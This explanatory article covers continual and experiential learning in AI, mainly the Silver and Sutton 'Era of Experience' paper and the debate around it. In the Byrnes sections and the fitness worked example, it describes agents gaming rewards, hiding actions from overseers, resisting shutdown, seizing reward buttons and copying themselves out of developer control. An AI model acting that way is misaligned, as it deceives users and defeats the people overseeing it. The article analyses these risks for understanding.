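# Expectations that experiential and continual learning will be AI's next paradigm

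## What does it mean for an AI system to learn from experience?

Continual learning is an AI system's ability to acquire lasting knowledge and skills while people are using it, without losing what it learned before. Experiential learning is learning mainly from the results of the system's own actions, rather than from text, images or examples that people have made. The AI systems in wide use in 2026 do a lot of experiential learning before release but very little continual learning afterward. In 2025, several prominent researchers and heads of AI labs predicted that the next major advance would come from systems that do both.

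### How developers train a language model, and why they then stop

Today's chatbots and office assistants run on large language models. These are neural networks, very large sets of simple connected units, that take in text and produce more text one token (a short word or a piece of one) at a time. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them little by little to improve the output, so what the model learns is stored in its weights.

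A language model is trained in stages. In pretraining, it predicts the next token in an enormous quantity of human writing, and the training algorithm adjusts its weights slightly after each error. Fine-tuning on smaller sets of worked examples and on people's ratings of its answers then teaches it to follow instructions and keep to the developer's policies. Next, developers apply reinforcement learning to tasks with checkable answers. The model attempts a maths or programming problem many times, a program checks each result, and the training algorithm makes the steps that led to correct results more likely. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview podcast on AI, wrote in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that a whole supply chain of companies now builds environments in which models practise using a web browser or Excel. He pointed out that people do not need to rehearse every program they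 might one day have to use.

Then the developer freezes the weights and releases the model. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia et al., 2024) says that nearly all deep learning has two phases, one in which the weights change and another in which they stay constant while people use the network. A user who tells a chatbot that it did well does not change its weights. *Teaching AI to learn*, an early 2026 article in Transformer, says one reason for this is to protect the model. If a model updated on every piece of feedback, malicious users could easily corrupt it, and enough well-meaning users would probably wear away its original training.

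There is also a technical reason. Dohare and colleagues report that training on new data as it arrives usually works badly, because the new data has either too much effect or too little. They say the common remedy has been to discard the old network and train a new one from scratch on old and new data together, which can cost millions of dollars in computation for a large language model. Developers have cheaper options, such as continuing to train an existing model on a mix of new and old text, but they still do this training in-house, in large batches, between releases.

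### An office assistant from Monday to Friday

Suppose a company gives its sales manager an assistant built on a frozen model. The assistant can open spreadsheets, send email and search the company's files. This makes it an agent, meaning that it takes a series of actions towards a goal and observes the results.

On Monday the manager asks for the monthly sales report. Everything the assistant works with is in its context, the text that the model receives as input each time it produces a token. The context holds the developer's standing instructions, the manager's request, the spreadsheet rows, the result of each action and the assistant's own drafts. The first draft counts a refund in the month of the refund, but this company counts it in the month of the original sale. The manager points this out, and from then on the figures are right. This is in-context learning. The correction changes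 the output because it is now part of the input, and the weights do not change. Contexts can be long (Transformer puts that of Gemini 1.5 Pro, an old Google model, at about two million tokens, or some 25 novels), but by default the context ends with the session.

The refund error therefore comes back on Tuesday. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes this as normal for deployed agents, which start from zero on a difficult request even if they resolved the same one the day before. All three work for a company that makes memory systems for agents, so they have a commercial interest in the problem, but their description is uncontroversial.

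The usual fix is persistent memory, meaning notes or other records that the agent saves and reads in later sessions. On Monday the assistant writes one line to a file: when reporting monthly sales, count refunds in the month of the original sale. On Tuesday the software puts that line back into the context, and the first draft is correct. Transformer compares an agent with this kind of memory to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

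Notes can also fail by leaving things out. On Wednesday the manager sets a job so long that the context fills up, and the model writes a summary to continue from, a step that engineers call compaction. The model loses anything the summary omits. Tablan and colleagues cite a measurement by Zahn and Chana in which compaction lost 60% of the facts in the context and dropped constraints on the agent's behaviour without warning. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay on how far such notes can go, treats memory files as functionally the same as compaction.

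On Thursday the opposite failure occurs. The manager asks about staff holidays, and the answer includes a remark about refunds. The same essay reports that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, gave great weight to notes at the start of its context even when they were irrelevant to the request. Claude, Anthropic's model, ignored the irrelevant note in the same test. The essay predicts that models will keep getting better at this, which seems very likely.

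*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test in which agents work through five successive assignments in one job, distinguishes five kinds of knowledge that carry over from one assignment to the next: tools and skills, dependence on earlier data, strategy, the user's preferences, and the rules of the profession. A new human colleague in the sales office would have learned something of each kind by Friday. She would know that the export button drops the last column, where Monday's corrected figures are, and that Friday's forecast depends on them. She would ask the warehouse for its numbers before lunch, because nobody there answers afterwards. She would put the total in the first paragraph, because the manager reads no further, and she would know the refund rule.

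Nearly all of this could go into a memory file if the assistant wrote it down. The file even has an advantage over the colleague, since the company can copy it to every other assistant the same evening. The change in the colleague herself is harder to fit in a file. Her fifth report takes half as long as her first, and she spots a wrong total before she can say what is wrong with it. She never put most of that skill into words. The assistant has better notes on Friday than it had on Monday, but its weights haven't changed.

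### What counts as continual learning

Some of the disagreement over whether current systems "learn" is about the word. Transformer reserves it for changes to the weights, so an assistant with a memory file cannot learn from its mistakes however good the file is. *Continual Learning Exam* has a wider definition, which its designers write as a single update rule:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the weights, s for whatever the system keeps outside them (notes, saved procedures, files), e for the experience available at step n, and U for the process that uses experience to update θ or s. A frozen model is the special case where θ is fixed and only s changes. The older research field focused mostly on θ. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) defines continual learning as learning step by step from a changing stream of data,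 so that new learning adds to the old without overwriting it. For language models, the emphasis has moved to s. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) notes that the field now largely treats the problem as managing context.

Subramani, Arike and colleagues, in *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a sequence of posts published on the forum LessWrong in 2026, have a definition that covers both and allows for degrees. For them an agent is a continual learner if its use after release leaves persistent changes in it. It is an effective one to the extent that it meets three criteria:

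1. It undergoes such persistent updates constantly.
2. It gains useful knowledge and abilities from them efficiently.
3. It does not catastrophically forget what it could already do.

An update may change the weights, the context, a store of memories, the program around the model, or its tools. Persistence is a matter of degree, because a lesson only has to last as long as it is useful, so a very long context counts as a weak form of continual learning. The third criterion concerns overwriting. A change to the weights can destroy an old skill, whereas closing a session only returns the model to its released state. On this account, the sales assistant with its memory file is already a continual learner, but a poor one. Its updates last, but they happen only when something prompts a note, and each note covers only what somebody managed to put into words.

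The third criterion is the most open to argument. People also forget, yet we still consider them able to learn. Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues (2026) object in *To Retain or to Adapt?* that research on continual learning rests on an often unstated assumption that a lifelong learner should come close to a system trained on all its tasks at once. In a world that changes, some old knowledge is worth losing. Subramani and colleagues allow for this by requiring only that the forgetting not be catastrophic.

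Experiential learning concerns the source of the lessons, while continual learning concerns when they arrive and whether they last. A system can have either without the other. The reinforcement learning that developers carry out before release is experiential, since the model learns from the results of its own attempts, but it stops when developers freeze the weights. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) trains models on eight languages in turn, then repeats the cycle. This is a continual learning problem but not an experiential one, because the models learn only from text that people wrote. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) combines the two in a system that updates an agent's weights during deployment, using the agent's own record of what it did.

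Learning from experience can be hard to distinguish from instruction. Tablan and colleagues ran their agent on simulated bank customers under two kinds of feedback. In one condition, the agent was told after each conversation only whether the outcome was right or wrong, and had to work out the lesson itself. In the other, it also received the verified sequence of correct actions after a failure. Only the first is experiential learning in a strict sense. The sales assistant's refund rule was instruction, because the manager supplied it.

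### Catastrophic forgetting and loss of plasticity

Catastrophic forgetting is the rapid and drastic loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. It happens because all of a network's knowledge shares the same weights, so training on a second task moves them towards values that suit that task, and probably away from those that suited the first. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, and Ratcliff in 1990, showed that even a little training on new material wiped out the old. Van de Ven and colleagues recount that in 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and his co-authors had hoped the damage would be mild, reasoning that many small changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on older tasks. The same network can learn both tasks well when examples of the two alternate, so the problem is not a lack of capacity. But alternating means keeping the old data and training on it again, which takes more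 storage and computation as the data grows. Methods that protect old weights tend to make new learning harder, a trade-off researchers call the stability-plasticity dilemma.

Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn anything new. Dohare and colleagues demonstrated it by training a network on a long series of small tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats from houses. The tasks did not get harder, and the network reached up to 88% correct on the early ones. By the 2,000th task, it did about as well as a linear network, one of the simplest kinds, or worse. They found the same decline in a simulated ant-like robot that learned to walk by trial and error. Its walking improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed every attempt, although its surroundings had not changed. In both experiments, many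 of the network's units had become almost inactive. Resetting a tiny proportion of the least-used units to random values at each step kept the networks able to learn.

How much either problem affects today's large models is disputed. Andrew Lampinen, a researcher who has worked on both, argued in a May 2026 post, *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, that size and pretraining have greatly reduced them. His best argument is that developers already train language models in a sequence of very different stages, which would not work if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before. Transformer, however, mentions some evidence that larger language models forget more. Lampinen's argument is convincing for a few stages that a developer plans and monitors, but less so for thousands of unplanned updates during ordinary use, which the sales assistant would need.

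Plasticity has now been measured in language models, though only in small ones. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues paused their cycle of languages at intervals to test how quickly a copy of each model could learn Vietnamese. All the models, which had from 5 million to 314 million weights, eventually learned it more slowly, though the effect was small and appeared later in the larger models. Their fitted curve, extrapolated well beyond these sizes, suggests that a model with a billion weights would begin to lose plasticity after about 1.8 trillion tokens, and one with seven billion after about 9 trillion. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) attributes much of the problem to the abrupt task switches common in experiments, and finds that networks stay plastic for longer when the change is gradual. The language experiments only partly support this, because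 the smaller models lost plasticity even when all eight languages were mixed together from the start, though the one with 27 million weights took longer to do so.

Learning from experience matters for safety because many methods of evaluating and aligning AI systems assume a single model that does not change, as Stephanie Chan points out in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*. Subramani and colleagues argue in a later post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, that an agent that keeps learning could acquire different goals after its release, when the developer's safety training is no longer the last training to shape it. Some alignment researchers link the arrival of this ability to a "sharp left turn", a predicted moment when an AI's capabilities extend to new domains but its alignment does not.

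## What did Silver and Sutton predict in "Welcome to the Era of Experience"?

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton predicted that a new generation of AI agents would reach superhuman ability by learning mostly from the results of their own actions. Both had spent their careers on reinforcement learning. Sutton, a professor at the University of Alberta, invented several of its main techniques and won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Silver, his former student, led the work at Google DeepMind on AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The paper, a preprint of a chapter for an MIT Press book, has eight pages of text and reports no new experiments. It relies on argument and a few results from elsewhere.

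### Why human data would not be enough

Language models gained their wide range of abilities by imitating people. Silver and Sutton acknowledge this success but doubt that imitation can produce superhuman ability in mathematics, programming or science. One reason they give is that most of the human-made data that could still improve a strong model has already been used in training or soon will be. They say progress is demonstrably slowing as a result, but they cite no measurement of this.

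The other difficulty would remain even with unlimited text. Human data doesn't contain theorems that nobody has proved or drugs that nobody has invented, so a system that only imitates people cannot reach them. This is the better of the two arguments, but it rules out less than it seems to, because many discoveries combine ideas that different people had already written down, and a model that has read all of them is well placed to combine them.

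Silver and Sutton argue that an improving agent will soon outgrow any fixed method of generating synthetic data, whereas the data from its own experience gets better as the agent improves. When a chess program plays against itself, for example, its opponent gets stronger at the same rate it does.

### Three eras

Silver and Sutton set their prediction in a short history, with a rough chart of how much of the field's effort and computing went into reinforcement learning in each era. In the era of simulation, reinforcement learning systems matched or beat people at backgammon, Go, chess, poker and StarCraft II, which all have a simulator and an exact score. The same methods did not carry over to open-ended problems, where the possible rewards are many and vague. In the era of human data that followed, language models could handle a wide range of tasks, and most researchers dropped learning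 from experience in favour of imitation and human ratings.

Silver and Sutton think AI lost a capacity for discovery when the field turned to language models. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned only by playing itself, found strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play. They expect the era of experience to combine that capacity with the breadth of a language model.

Silver and Sutton thought that existing technology, with suitable algorithms, was a strong enough foundation for the transition. They called the transition imminent and said it might already have started, but gave no date. This makes the prediction hard to test, since almost any growth in reinforcement learning after 2025 could count in its favour. Their description of the agents is easier to test.

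### What the new agents would be like

Silver and Sutton predict agents that operate in a stream of experience, a sequence of observations and actions lasting months or years, instead of in separate sessions. Their examples are a health assistant that tracks a user's sleep and diet through wearable devices, a language tutor, and a scientific agent that searches for a new material. A long stream would let an agent pursue long-term goals by taking steps that have no immediate benefit, or even do some harm, but help later.

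It would also act outside conversation by operating a computer through the same screen a person uses, running code, and remotely controlling a telescope or a laboratory robot arm.

Silver and Sutton predict that agents' rewards will come from the environment. When developers train a chatbot on human ratings, a rater decides whether an answer looks good before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement and argue that it limits the agent, which cannot learn a strategy that the raters undervalue. A grounded reward measures what happened afterwards, such as exam results for a tutoring agent, tensile strength for an agent designing materials, or carbon dioxide levels for an agent working on the climate. People can still supply a grounded reward if they report consequences. For example, someone who eats a cake can report whether it was tasty, whereas an expert who approves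 the recipe after only reading it is prejudging.

Finally, its reasoning would not copy human thought. Silver and Sutton argue that an agent that had learned to reason from the people of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People needed experiments to move from each way of thinking to the next. Silver and Sutton suggest that agents build a world model, which learns to predict the effects of their actions, and use it to plan. The health assistant could predict how going to a gym or listening to a health podcast would affect a user's heart rate, and base its recommendations on that.

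In a footnote to the paper, Silver and Sutton write that an agent may adapt by any means, whether its weights change or it only adjusts to feedback in its context. By that definition of continual learning, an AI office assistant that keeps good notes could belong to the era of experience. Sutton has since taken a much stricter view.

### AlphaProof and the perfect checker

Silver and Sutton's main evidence that the new era had begun is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard in 2024 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. AlphaProof writes its proofs in a formal language, so a program can check every step. According to Silver and Sutton, it started from about 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years, and its reinforcement learning algorithm then generated about 100 million more by working with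 the checker. They add that it came to prove theorems very differently from human mathematicians. They also cite the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, whose researchers reported that a language model had developed its own problem-solving strategies once given the right incentives.

This is good evidence that experience can far surpass human data where a quick and reliable check exists. The checker does not accept an invalid proof, so the algorithm can earn the reward only by doing what people wanted. Checking also takes little compute, so the algorithm can fail millions of times. Most of these conditions are missing elsewhere. A health assistant, for example, cannot make 100 million attempts on its one user, and a rising number on her wristband may not mean that she is fitter.

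Sutton has since made much the same distinction. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, Patel said that reinforcement learning had enabled language models to win gold at the same olympiad, and asked why it would not extend to other fields. Sutton answered that mathematics is different because working out the consequences of assumptions is close to pure computation, whereas an agent has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world. In a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said that planning works in games and mathematics because people already know the rules, and that the field had no example of a system that learned a model of its world and then planned with it.

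That claim was too strong, and Sutton conceded at the time that there was probably some odd counterexample. One is MuZero, a DeepMind program that Silver worked on and the 2025 paper cites. It learned its own model of Go, chess, shogi and Atari games and planned with it. But these are all games with exact scores, so Sutton's main point still holds, and it is a reason not to read very much into AlphaProof.

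AlphaProof also provides little evidence about streams, because it works on theorems one at a time. And it did not learn from scratch, which matters for a dispute Sutton later had with Patel.

### A reward for "improve my fitness"

A general assistant cannot simply maximise profit or step counts, because its users want different things. In reinforcement learning, the reward function turns what has happened into a single number, which the agent learns to increase. As one solution, Silver and Sutton suggest making this function a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the world. If the user says "improve my fitness", the network returns some function of her heart rate, sleep and steps. She also says from time to time how satisfied she is, and her feedback adjusts the network.

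They describe this as bi-level optimisation. At the lower level, the agent maximises its reward. At the upper level, a second process tries to make the user more satisfied by changing how the network computes that reward. They hope that a little human feedback could steer a lot of autonomous learning.

A made-up case shows how this might go. Suppose the network is just a sum:

reward = w × (daily steps ÷ 1,000) + hours of sleep + (70 − resting heart rate)

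The weight on steps, w, starts at 1. The user begins with 5,000 steps, 6.5 hours of sleep and a resting heart rate of 70, which gives a reward of 11.5. The agent has come up with two plans. It could coach her properly for two months, or it could suggest that she wear her tracker on her wrist instead of her hip, where it is more comfortable and also counts arm movements as steps.

| | Coaching | Tracker on the wrist |
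|---|---|---|
| Steps on the tracker | 8,000 | 14,000 |
| Hours of sleep | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Resting heart rate | 66 | 70 |
| Reward with w = 1 | 19.5 | 20.5 |
| Reward with w = 0.3 | 13.9 | 10.7 |
| Reward with w = 1.5 | 23.5 | 27.5 |

At the starting weight, the wrist trick beats two months of coaching, and it works by tomorrow.

Suppose she notices after a few weeks that the stairs still leave her out of breath, and she rates the assistant 3 out of 10. The upper level cuts w to 0.3, and coaching now scores higher than the trick. This is how Silver and Sutton intend the mechanism to work. But she might equally look at her phone, see 14,000 steps and rate the assistant 9. The upper level then raises w to 1.5, and the trick's lead grows from one point to four. Her feedback corrects the reward only if she can tell that something is wrong, and the trick has raised the step count she looks at.

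Delayed harm is another problem. If a plan raises her steps too fast, she might rate it 8 out of 10 for twelve weeks, then injure her knee and rate it 1. Her average rating over the thirteen weeks would still be about 7.5. The agent could also end up optimizing for the ratings themselves. In a footnote, Silver and Sutton say that one may also view the human feedback as the agent's single overall objective, with the grounded signals as a means to it. On that reading, a well-timed congratulatory message that raises a rating from 6 to 8 counts as much as a health improvement that does the same.

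### The stated risks and the claimed safety benefits

Silver and Sutton warn that agents that can solve long-term problems could displace workers. An agent that pursues a distant goal by itself gives people fewer chances to step in, so people need more reason to trust it. Agents that no longer learn from human data or think in human terms may also be harder to interpret. Silver and Sutton accept that experiential learning will increase certain safety risks and that a safe transition needs more research, but they also claim it has three benefits.

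The first safety benefit Silver and Sutton list is adaptation. A frozen system cannot notice that the world has changed, whereas an experiential agent could adjust to a pandemic or find a way around broken hardware. More importantly, they write, it could recognise that its behaviour is causing people concern or distress, and change. But an agent that recognises distress might not treat it as a reason to stop. If a user frowns at a suggestion, the agent might drop it, or it might learn to make it when she is in a better mood. An agent that can find a way around broken hardware might also find a way around a device that blocks it on purpose, because the two would look similar to it.

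They also argue that people could correct a bad reward gradually. In the old thought experiment, an AI with the goal of making paperclips uses up the whole Earth. They say signs of human concern would change the reward long before that point, much as people revise the goals they set each other after somebody games the system. They add that, as with people, there is no guarantee of perfect alignment. The argument is reasonable for harms that build up slowly and visibly, but it assumes that the agent doesn't interfere with the feedback, and it doesn't address harms that happen all at once.

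The last benefit is that physical experience takes time. Even a drug that an AI designs quickly still needs trials, and this might naturally slow AI self-improvement. That is surely right for medicine and materials, but much less clear for work done on a computer, which includes much of AI research. The paper's own best example generated 100 million proofs without a laboratory. How much the slowness of physical experience would delay a dangerous transition depends on which kind of work matters most.

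### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes published a long and angry response, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, on 24 April 2025. Byrnes works full-time on how to align the kind of reinforcement learning agent that the paper describes. He agrees that such agents are the likely future of powerful AI, but he thinks the paper's reward proposal would produce something like a human sociopath, cooperative as long as that benefits it and otherwise indifferent to whether its users live or die.

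His main objection is specification gaming, which means scoring well in a way the programmer never intended. The fitness agent could strap the tracker to a paint shaker, drug the user to lengthen her sleep, or force her to do endless cardio and stop her from switching the agent off. An agent with five years to teach somebody Spanish could steal money in case it came in useful, or bribe the examiner. These examples are cartoonish, but the wrist trick is a milder version of the paint shaker.

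Silver had tried to answer this kind of objection in advance on a DeepMind podcast. He said that a system that understood people's signals of distress and happiness would change its mix of goals as soon as its paperclips began to upset them, but added that he did not claim to have the answers. Byrnes replies that such an agent could also raise its score by making people show less distress, by force if it could.

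Byrnes also discusses the bi-level scheme, though he warns that the paper describes it briefly and he may have misread it. Even if the upper level can build the reward out of 100 different signals, choosing among the possible rewards does not help if all of them lead to dangerous behaviour. Byrnes calls such a space a "100-dimensional snake pit". In the made-up case, after the poor rating cut w to 0.3, coaching scored 13.9 and the wrist trick 10.7. In a third plan, the agent could talk the user into asking for a beta blocker, a heart medicine that slows the pulse without making anyone fitter. Her steps and sleep would stay the same and her resting heart rate would fall to 63. This plan would have come last of the three at the old weight, with 18.5, but comes first at the new weight, with 15.0. Her correction therefore put coaching ahead of the wrist trick, but it put the beta blocker ahead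 of both.

Byrnes gives examples of rewards that can be gamed and challenges anyone to write down a reward function so that he can explain how to game it, though he does not prove that every possible reward is bad. A reward network built on a language model might capture what "improve my fitness" means far better than a weighted sum does, but he thinks a learned reward would still be gamed, in a different form. In *Foom & Doom 2* (June 2025), a follow-up, he stressed that developers write reward functions in code and not in natural language, so he expects these failures to return in force with the next paradigm.

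He accepts that correction works for now. Developers train an agent, see what it does, switch it off and fix the reward, and he expects this loop to keep producing impressive and profitable systems for quite a while. He thinks it will fail once an agent plans well enough to foresee the correction. The agent would then treat a programmer who might switch it off as an obstacle, which it could get around by hiding what it is doing. If he is right, good behaviour from early agents is weak evidence of how later ones will behave, and the change could be abrupt.

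Better rewards would not fix a further problem. Agents of this kind choose between plans with a value function, a learned estimate of future reward, which can be wrong in situations unlike those in training. The true reward corrects the estimate only afterwards, which Byrnes points out is too late if the agent's plan was to copy itself out of the developer's control. He thinks people show how far the estimate and the reward can diverge. Many avoid an addictive drug because their learned estimate counts against it, even though their brain's reward system would certainly reward taking it.

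A commenter on Byrnes's post made the good objection that AlphaZero and the mathematics systems had rewards that were nearly impossible to cheat. Where cheating is easy, an agent that cheats does not become very capable, so developers may have to solve specification gaming before they can build anything dangerous. Byrnes answered that a cruder fix would be enough for business. A company could give a person a reward button and tell her to press it only once she is sure the work has succeeded. The resulting agent could earn a great deal of money, but nothing in its training would stop it from seizing the button once it was able to. The commenter still thought that people can check an AI's work more reliably than Byrnes allows, and this seems to be their main disagreement.

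Byrnes asked Silver and Sutton for an actual reward function, preferably in pseudocode. Sutton replied on X within about a day, and Byrnes answered him. Five months later, Patel asked Sutton what the reward of a general agent would be. Sutton said that it was arbitrary, giving the examples of winning for a chess player and nuts for a squirrel, and that it might also include something for understanding the environment better. The reward is arbitrary in the theory, but that does not answer Byrnes's objection. At a Shanghai conference that same month, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), Sutton said that organisations and people who benefit from the fear of AI were stoking it.

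Part of the disagreement may go beyond rewards. Sutton told Patel that succession from humans to digital intelligence, or to augmented humans, is inevitable. He argued that nobody governs the whole world, that researchers will figure out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. He encouraged people to think of such AIs as offspring. Patel accepted all four steps but said that parents still try to give their children good values. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values to give, though he agreed that change should be voluntary. Someone who holds Sutton's view has less reason than Byrnes to demand a guarantee that AIs will keep doing what people want.

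### Sutton's case against language models

Silver and Sutton were fairly positive about language models in the 2025 paper, writing that the transition might already have started in them. Sutton has been more critical on his own. In June 2025, he showed an audience a video of an infant exploring its toys to illustrate a way of gaining new knowledge that language models lack, according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025). In September, he told Patel that language models were the wrong place to start.

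Sutton defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and he thinks a goal has to concern the world. He doesn't count predicting the next token as a goal because it changes nothing in the world. Without a goal, he argued, no output is the right one, so the system can't check its knowledge while people use it. He also argued that language models predict what a person would say rather than what will happen, and that they don't change when something unexpected happens. Patel objected that they visibly change course within a single chain of reasoning, but Sutton did not accept that this was the same thing.

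Patel also suggested that a language model could supply sensible first guesses, so that an agent gets some answers right and can learn from them. Sutton agreed that nothing in principle stops people from starting with human knowledge, but he pointed to the history of the field. His widely read 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" had argued that methods that scale with computing power keep beating those that build in human knowledge. He told Patel that researchers who begin with human knowledge get locked into it, though he admitted that his explanation of why was speculation. The paper's own best example supports Patel on this point, because AlphaProof began with 100,000 human proofs and this did not hurt its performance.

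Sutton and Patel also disagreed about how children learn. Sutton thinks infants try things out and almost never imitate. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's argument that nobody could work out alone all the steps of hunting and preparing a seal in the Arctic, so each generation has to copy the last. Sutton accepted this but considered such copying a small addition to trial and error. He thinks understanding a squirrel would get us most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

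Sutton and Patel came closest to agreeing about work. Sutton said that the world is too big for anyone to teach an agent everything in advance, and that an employee becomes useful by learning about particular colleagues and what they like. In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel described imitation as reinforcement learning with episodes one token long. He expected language models to reach artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) first, and then to build systems that follow Sutton's vision.

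### Oak Lab and Ineffable Intelligence

Silver and Sutton have both since started companies. Sutton founded Oak Lab with Khurram Javed, a former student, and the two explained it in 2026 on the podcast of Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm. They start from the big world hypothesis, which Javed had written up as a paper. It holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, not least because it contains all the other agents. An agent can therefore only roughly approximate the world and must keep adjusting its approximation to whichever part of the world it is in, so a frozen model will fall behind however much it learned before release.

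The hypothesis also leads them to reject synthetic data, which Sutton called "a big mistake". Javed gave the example of a drone that steers by echolocation. Engineers would have to know what good training data looked like before they could generate any, while the drone could collect its own by flying. Sonya Huang of Sequoia Capital objected that the newest self-driving car companies had successfully trained mainly in simulation. Javed asked how many engineers it had taken to build those simulations and keep repairing them. Javed's point about cost is fair, but companies will pay for simulations when the task is valuable enough.

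Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". One part of his cure is to have the system learn a separate step size for each weight, so that most weights barely move when it sees a new example. The other part builds on the random resetting of units that Dohare and colleagues tested on small networks. Sutton's claim is a forecast, since he hopes to combine the two well within a couple of years. Javed does not think the method could simply be applied to an existing language model, because a model has to learn its step sizes along with everything else, so he and Sutton would train a new one from scratch. Their target is a mind with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. Javed said that this is impossible with current hardware but might become possible in five to ten years.

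They sounded milder about human knowledge than Sutton had with Patel. Javed had no objection to any amount of pretraining, provided that learning continues afterwards. When asked whether today's assistants learn continually, given that they store memories of their users, Sutton said no, because their weights never change. That is a narrower standard for continual learning than the one in the footnote he had signed in 2025.

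Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is based in London, and its stated aim is to build a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge from its own experience. *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), published by its law firm, Cooley, on 27 April, gives a valuation of $5.1 billion and calls the round the largest seed investment in European history. The company was a few months old at the time. Sequoia and Lightspeed led the round, and SiliconANGLE's *Ineffable Intelligence raises $1.1B at $5.1B valuation to build an AI ‘superlearner’* (2026) lists Nvidia, Google and the British government's Sovereign AI Fund among the other investors.

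In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Sequoia's account of the investment, Huang and Lin say that the agent will learn without pretraining or imitation, working its way up from elementary motor skills. This goes well beyond the 2025 paper. They cite the precedent of AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without any human games and, by their figures, raised its Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) from about 3,700 to more than 5,000. As investors, they have a strong incentive to present the bet favorably, but even they call the timeline to superintelligence uncertain.

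Go has exact rules and a definite winner. Huang and Lin write that the new agent will learn "in a world built to teach it". If that means a simulated world, Silver is returning to the setting that his own paper blamed for keeping reinforcement learning away from real problems. Sutton now says that any simulation is microscopic compared with the real world. Huang and Lin do not say what the agent's reward would be. Byrnes thinks today's chatbots inherit habits from people, and that these habits give some reason to take the chatbots' kindness at face value. An agent trained without human text would lack those habits.

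## Who called continual learning the missing capability in 2025, and what did they expect?

Silver and Sutton wanted AI systems to learn from experience and discover things people don't know. Most of the others who called continual learning the missing capability in 2025 wanted an assistant that gets better at an ordinary job, and they disagreed about whether that was one year or twenty years away.

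Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast host, was probably the most influential person to call continual learning the missing capability in 2025. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel that November that Patel had advocated for continual learning more than other people had. Patel points out that he is not an AI researcher, and he earns money from sponsors of his interviews. The sponsors of his October interview with Andrej Karpathy included Google and Labelbox, a company that sells training data to AI developers. Labelbox, at least, has nothing to gain from his argument that more prepared training data will not turn a language model into a useful employee.

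### Patel's attempts to use language models as office help

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) estimated that he had spent more than a hundred hours building small language-model tools for post-production work. He asked the models to rewrite automatic transcripts to read as if a person had written them, pick out clips worth posting, and draft essays with him passage by passage. He thought these jobs should have suited the models perfectly because they are short, self-contained, and take in text and produce text. He rated the models 5 out of 10, and the experience made him push back his forecasts.

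He accepted that a model's first attempt at many tasks may beat the average person's, but complained that its work is no better in the second month, because he can reword the standing instructions but cannot give general feedback that the model builds on. He argued that people are valuable at work because they accumulate context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise. His own editors became extremely good by noticing what the audience liked and what excited him, without anyone having to design a training exercise for each part of their job.

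His best-known illustration is a saxophone lesson. A child normally learns by blowing into the instrument, listening and adjusting. Patel imagines a teacher who sends each pupil away after one mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next pupil reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker, but no set of notes would be good enough. The analogy is a little unfair, since playing an instrument is a physical skill and he had given the models work with words, much of which can be written down in notes.

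His account of writing essays with a model is better evidence. Its suggestions for the first few paragraphs were all bad. He would rewrite a paragraph, tell the model bluntly that this was what he had wanted, and then get good suggestions for the next one. The model had learned some of his taste, but it lost this when the session ended. Summaries didn't solve the problem. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, often undid an optimisation he had worked out with it, because the summary of their session left out the reason for the change.

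Patel therefore disagreed with two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken. They had told him on his podcast that white-collar jobs would be automated within five years even if AI progress stalled, because data on each task is so easy to collect. Patel thought that if progress stopped in June 2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. Claude 4 Opus could technically rewrite his transcripts, but he still paid a person to do it. The 25% is a guess he extrapolated from one small business, and it isn't a forecast, because it assumes no further progress.

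He did give two forecasts, each as a date at which he would take an even bet:

- By 2028, an AI could do his small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent general manager could in a week, including chasing missing receipts by email.
- By 2032, an AI could learn on the job as easily and quickly as a person, for any white-collar work. A video editor that he "hired" would after six months understand his preferences and his audience as deeply as a human editor would.

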